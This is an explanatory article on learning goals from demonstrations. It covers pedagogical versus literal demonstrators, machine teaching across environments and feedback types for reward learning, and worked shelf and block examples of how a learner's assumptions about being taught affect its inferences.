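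People showing someone a task often choose actions that make the goal clear, rather than just carrying the task out. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives the example of a green block and a red block that stand together, with a blue one further away. A teacher wants to show that blue should be next to green. If she moves the blue block over, the learner can't tell whether it was meant to be near the green block or the red one. If she moves the green block to the blue one instead, the goal is clear. Similarly, someone who would accept any spot on a shelf can show this by using three different spots.

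Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested the idea with simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 goals. One teacher learned only to achieve the goals, while a second also earned a reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. In situations designed to be ambiguous, the first teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent.

The learner inferred the goal of each demonstration with Bayes' rule, using its own policy to estimate how likely the movements were under each goal. Learners that the paper calls pragmatic also earned a reward for recognising their own goals from their own movements. The table shows how often the learners identified the right goal.

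| Teacher | Learner | After 100 demonstrations per goal | After 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Teaching | Ordinary | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

Teaching helped most when demonstrations were scarce, though that still meant 3,500 in total. With fewer than 100 per goal, no combination of teacher and learner mastered all the goals. With 100 per goal, the pragmatic learner gained more from an ordinary teacher than from one that demonstrated in order to teach. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that this learner has no model of the teacher, so the results don't show what happens when a learner expects to be taught.

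A teacher can also choose the environment and the type of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops, all from a teacher who makes no mistakes. They prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward that feedback in another environment would rule out. For example, if every route through a kitchen takes equally long to pass the stove, no feedback about those routes can show whether the person minds being near it.

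The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five comparisons, because each demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can also rank options that a flawless person never chooses. In the kitchen where the leftmost spot is the easiest to reach, flawless demonstrations cannot distinguish the narrow goal from the broad one. But the robot could ask whether she would prefer the cup in the second spot on the shelf or on the floor, if both were equally convenient. Someone with the narrow goal would have no preference and answer at random, so each answer favouring the shelf doubles the odds of the broad goal.

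The teaching method first lists everything that feedback in the training environments could reveal about the reward. It then picks a small set of environments that together cover the list, and then a small set of feedback within them. In tests with 50 grid layouts, ten of which the learner never saw during teaching, the learned reward led to no loss on the unseen layouts. Picking the same amount of feedback at random did worse. When the feedback was demonstrations, random picking reached only 5.2 layouts on average, which suggests a budget of about five or six demonstrations.

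These results therefore concern a handful of demonstrations, unlike the guarantees for unlimited data. However, the simulated teacher knew the true reward as a list of numbers and could calculate what every possible demonstration would reveal. A person at home doesn't know the reward in that form and can't do that calculation, although she may well think of using a different shelf spot each time.

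### When the person isn't teaching

A learner that expects to be taught also draws conclusions from what the person could have shown but didn't. Suppose someone moves a blue block next to a red one that already stands beside a green one. She may want only blue near red, or she may have the narrower goal of putting all three together. A learner that assumes she isn't trying to teach can't tell which. A learner that expects teaching infers that she wants all three together, because a teacher who wanted only blue near red would have moved the red block away from the green one. This inference has no basis if she was just tidying up and moved the blue block because it was easier to reach.

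In the shelf example, suppose the leftmost-spot goal and the whole-shelf goal have equal priors and the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A learner that assumes ordinary behaviour gives the whole-shelf goal a probability of 1/6 after seeing a cup placed in the leftmost spot, and 1 after seeing it placed anywhere else on the shelf. Now suppose a teacher chooses among the spots that satisfy her goal in proportion to the probability this learner would then give that goal. If she has the whole-shelf goal, she uses the leftmost spot one time in 25, compared with one time in five if she were simply acting. A learner that expects teaching therefore takes one cup there as 25 to 1 evidence for the leftmost-spot goal, rather than 5 to 1.

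The table shows the average probability that the learner gives to the person's real goal after one cup.

| What the person is doing | What the learner assumes | She wants the leftmost spot | She would accept the whole shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Acting | 83% | 83% |
| Teaching | Acting | 83% | 97% |
| Teaching | Teaching | 96% | 96% |
| Acting | Teaching | 96% | 81% |

A learner that wrongly expects to be taught harms only the person with the broad goal. When she uses the leftmost spot, the learner becomes much too confident that her goal is narrow, though the loss looks small because she uses that spot only one time in five. If she uses it three times, the learner computes odds of 15,625 to 1 for the narrow goal, compared with 125 to 1 for a learner that assumes she is just doing the task. If she always uses that spot out of habit, she will certainly mislead the learner.

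*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that expects teaching from a person who is simply acting always does worse than one that expects ordinary behaviour from a person who is teaching. The averages in the table, 88 and 90 per cent respectively, follow the same pattern. A robot that doesn't know whether it is being taught is therefore safer assuming that it isn't.

The learner could also allow for both possibilities, that the person is teaching and that she is simply acting. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to her simply acting throughout, three cups in the leftmost spot favour the narrow goal by about 1,200 to 1 instead of 15,625 to 1. The learner is still far too confident if she has a habit, because neither possibility includes one.
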